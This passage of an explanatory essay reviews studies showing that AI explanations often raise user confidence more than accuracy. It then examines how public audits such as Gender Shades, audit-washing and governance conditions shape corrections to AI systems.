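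None of the eight types of explanation reliably improved accuracy, but three substantially raised participants' confidence. Conditional sampling had the largest effect on confidence, with an odds ratio of 1.58. At that ratio, a participant with an even chance of reporting high confidence without an explanation would have a 61 percent chance with one.

The study can't rule out a useful benefit. The version of the explanation with the best accuracy had an odds ratio of 1.19 (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 1.7). If participants judged 80 percent of cases correctly without help, their true accuracy with this explanation could be between about 77 and 87 percent.

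Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. They asked 27 students to find the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. Each student answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, which was either a few lines of text or a heatmap. The researchers made the heatmap by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how much the model's score changed.

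| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Only the AI's answer made the students more accurate, and only the explanation made them more confident. A second experiment split 100 students into five groups of 20. The group without AI solved 24.6 percent of the puzzles, and the four groups with AI solved between 53.5 and 60.5 percent. Adding text, heatmaps or the AI's probabilities made no significant difference, though a modest effect could easily have gone undetected in groups this small.

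Explanations can also make people less discerning. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding explanations written by a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so average accuracy did not improve.

### Tasks where explanations helped

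In their third experiment, Cohen and colleagues got a very different result. They gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and chose questions on which the AI was right six times and wrong four times. A student's accuracy then depends on two abilities:

Accuracy = 0.6 × (share of right AI answers followed) + 0.4 × (share of wrong AI answers corrected)

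| What students saw with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the AI's explanations were better at both, and they were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60 percent. They still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

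Two other papers report benefits. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues, who gave non-experts either highlighted inputs or similar examples to help them classify census records and short biographies. Only the examples improved performance. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed two earlier experiments. All three kinds of explanation helped people detect deceptive text, but explanations hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. The reanalysis attributes the poor result to explanations that gave readers little new information.

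That suggests the findings conflict partly because an explanation helps if it adds information the person lacks. It probably also matters whether the person can check the explanation. A student can compare each step of an explanation with the argument in an LSAT question, but in the visual puzzles the student first has to translate the words into shapes. A fraud analyst who reads that the purchase amount raised the risk score learns something about the model, but not whether this purchase was fraudulent.

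Language can't be the whole reason, because the experts also explained the LSAT questions in words and their explanations helped much less. The two tasks also used different AI models. In the puzzles, the model often divided its probabilities among several answers, so students could see that its prediction was uncertain. In the LSAT questions, it often put nearly all the probability on one answer, even when that answer was wrong. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which difference mattered, because all of this changed at once. Their LSAT result also comes from 20 students per group and ten questions, so it needs repeating.

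These experiments tested people who judge cases, not the people the decisions affect. Seeing her inputs could still help Ana find a missed payment recorded in error, even if it didn't improve a loan officer's judgment.

### Companies named in a public audit

An audit can help the next applicant only if the organization acts on it. The best-known evidence that organizations do comes from face analysis. Gender Shades, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how well software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that sells Face++, could tell men from women in photographs of members of parliament. The software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018.

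*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the Gender Shades test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. For each company, the table shows the difference in error rates between the group its software classified worst and the group it classified best.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017, percentage points | Gap in August 2018, percentage points |
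|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | no | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | no | not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and did not rise for lighter-skinned men.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody had tested those two companies in 2017, so they may have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates, which is some direct evidence of its influence. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors at once also helped, because no company wanted to be the only one that hadn't fixed the problem.

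The correction did not extend to all facial recognition software. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested software that checks whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. IBM tried to fix the data by building a more diverse collection of faces, but it used photographs from Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

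Larger changes came in June 2020, during the protests over racism and policing in the United States. IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress regulated the technology. The audit had given critics of these products evidence, but the timing suggests that the protests influenced the companies' decisions more.

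### Audits used for reputation

A company can also order an audit for publicity. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) uses the term "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that give false assurance that a company complies with laws or norms. It describes a privacy assessment that Google submitted to American regulators, which suggested perfect compliance although courts had ruled against Google over its services during the same period. Such an assessment judges a company's conduct against its own goals, so it is easier to pass than an audit against an outside standard.

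Even an honest audit may change little. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit of its policies. The auditors' final report, published in July 2020, was severe, calling some of Facebook's decisions to leave up posts by President Trump significant setbacks for civil rights. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals but not all, and the company was not obliged to adopt any. The next year, disclosures by the whistleblower Frances Haugen renewed criticism of the same shortcomings. Laura Murphy, one of the auditors, said the audit had achieved important results that the crisis overshadowed.

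The German Marshall Fund concludes that damage to a company's reputation is not enough to force reform. The face-analysis companies are a partial counterexample, but their problem was easier to fix. They could lower a published error rate by retraining a product, which also made it more accurate overall. Facebook's auditors were questioning how the company used its power over political speech, and Facebook had no competitor's score to beat.

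### Seeing a system and governing it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question the idea that seeing inside a system enables people to govern it. They list ten limitations of transparency, the most basic being that it may have no connection to power. Exposure works by shaming an organization or prompting someone to intervene. If the organization can't be shamed and nobody is able to intervene, it can carry on as before, and the public may only become more cynical. They cite data brokers as an industry that has so far withstood calls for openness.

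Disclosure can also hide information, because an organization that has to share its records can release so many that nobody finds the important ones. It also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and decide what to do. *Transparent to whom* (2018) argues that nobody can hold an algorithm's operators to account unless an audience can examine the algorithm critically. Ananny and Crawford would rather examine how the technology and the people and institutions around it work together than focus on what is inside the software.

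Regulators, journalists and courts need evidence before they can use their power. Raji and colleagues credit audits by outsiders with successful lawsuits, congressional hearings, and the recall or redesign of algorithms. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited Gender Shades in letters to three federal agencies, and civil rights groups used it to press Amazon to stop selling face recognition to law enforcement. Lawyers also seek this kind of help. Scheffler (2026), in *Opening AI's black box*, reports that a book on auditing began when a human rights lawyer negotiating a settlement with a social media platform contacted one of the book's authors.

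These are successes that people remember, so we can't use them to judge how often audits work. In a less selective account of several audits, Geiger and co-authors (2024) report that none of the audits resolved the dispute that prompted it. They still consider them worthwhile because the audits gave the people affected an opening to negotiate over how institutions used the systems.

The critique and the reply are compatible, because evidence that changes nothing by itself can still help someone with the power to act. A law that requires publication but no particular result, such as New York City's hiring law, is closer to what Ananny and Crawford warn against.

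### From a finding to a correction

In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) accepts much of this critique. He writes that an audit produces information that other people, such as regulators or civil society groups, have to understand and apply. They may use it to establish who was responsible for a past failure or to write rules that prevent the next one.

How much people can do with the information depends on its quality. A company will find it harder to dispute an audit's findings if the auditor is independent, has access suited to the question, and states the audit's scope, thresholds and sampling limits. For example, if a residents' group tests a lender with invented applicants, the lender can object that real applicants are different. That objection is harder to make if the group uses records of people who actually applied. Some harms emerge too slowly for an audit to detect.

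Someone then has to have the authority to act. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue that understanding how a system works should not by itself be a reason to permit its use. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think, because there are examinations, monitoring, liability and ways to withdraw a license. The paper proposes six conditions for using AI in high-stakes decisions: a defined use, independent checks, monitoring, a named responsible party, a way for people to appeal, and triggers agreed in advance for withdrawing the system. Each condition scores 1 if it is in place and 0 if it isn't, and the lowest score decides:

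Coverage = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

Suppose Ana's lender meets the first five conditions but has never decided what finding would make it stop using its model. Its average is high, at 0.83, but its coverage is 0, so it would not get permission.

The rule is an untested proposal, and a lender could score 1 for an appeals procedure that never changes a decision. Konrad and colleagues partly address this by asking for the results of appeals and how long an organization takes to act after it crosses a threshold. Monitoring is often missing even where regulators approve products in advance. In a review the paper cites, only 9.0 percent of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States included a planned study of the device's performance after release.

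An outsider should also repeat the test after the correction. IBM reported that its updated software misclassified 3.46 percent of darker-skinned women, using its own version of the Gender Shades test. Raji and Buolamwini found an error rate of 16.97 percent for the same group. IBM had counted only the results in which the software was more than 99 percent confident.

Repeating a test shows whether the system's decisions are now correct, but it doesn't help people already affected by wrong ones. If an audit finds that a credit bureau has been recording on-time payments as missed, the bureau can fix its software so that the next applicant gets a correct score. Applicants who were refused loans because of the error will still be without them unless the lender searches its logs for those cases and reconsiders them.
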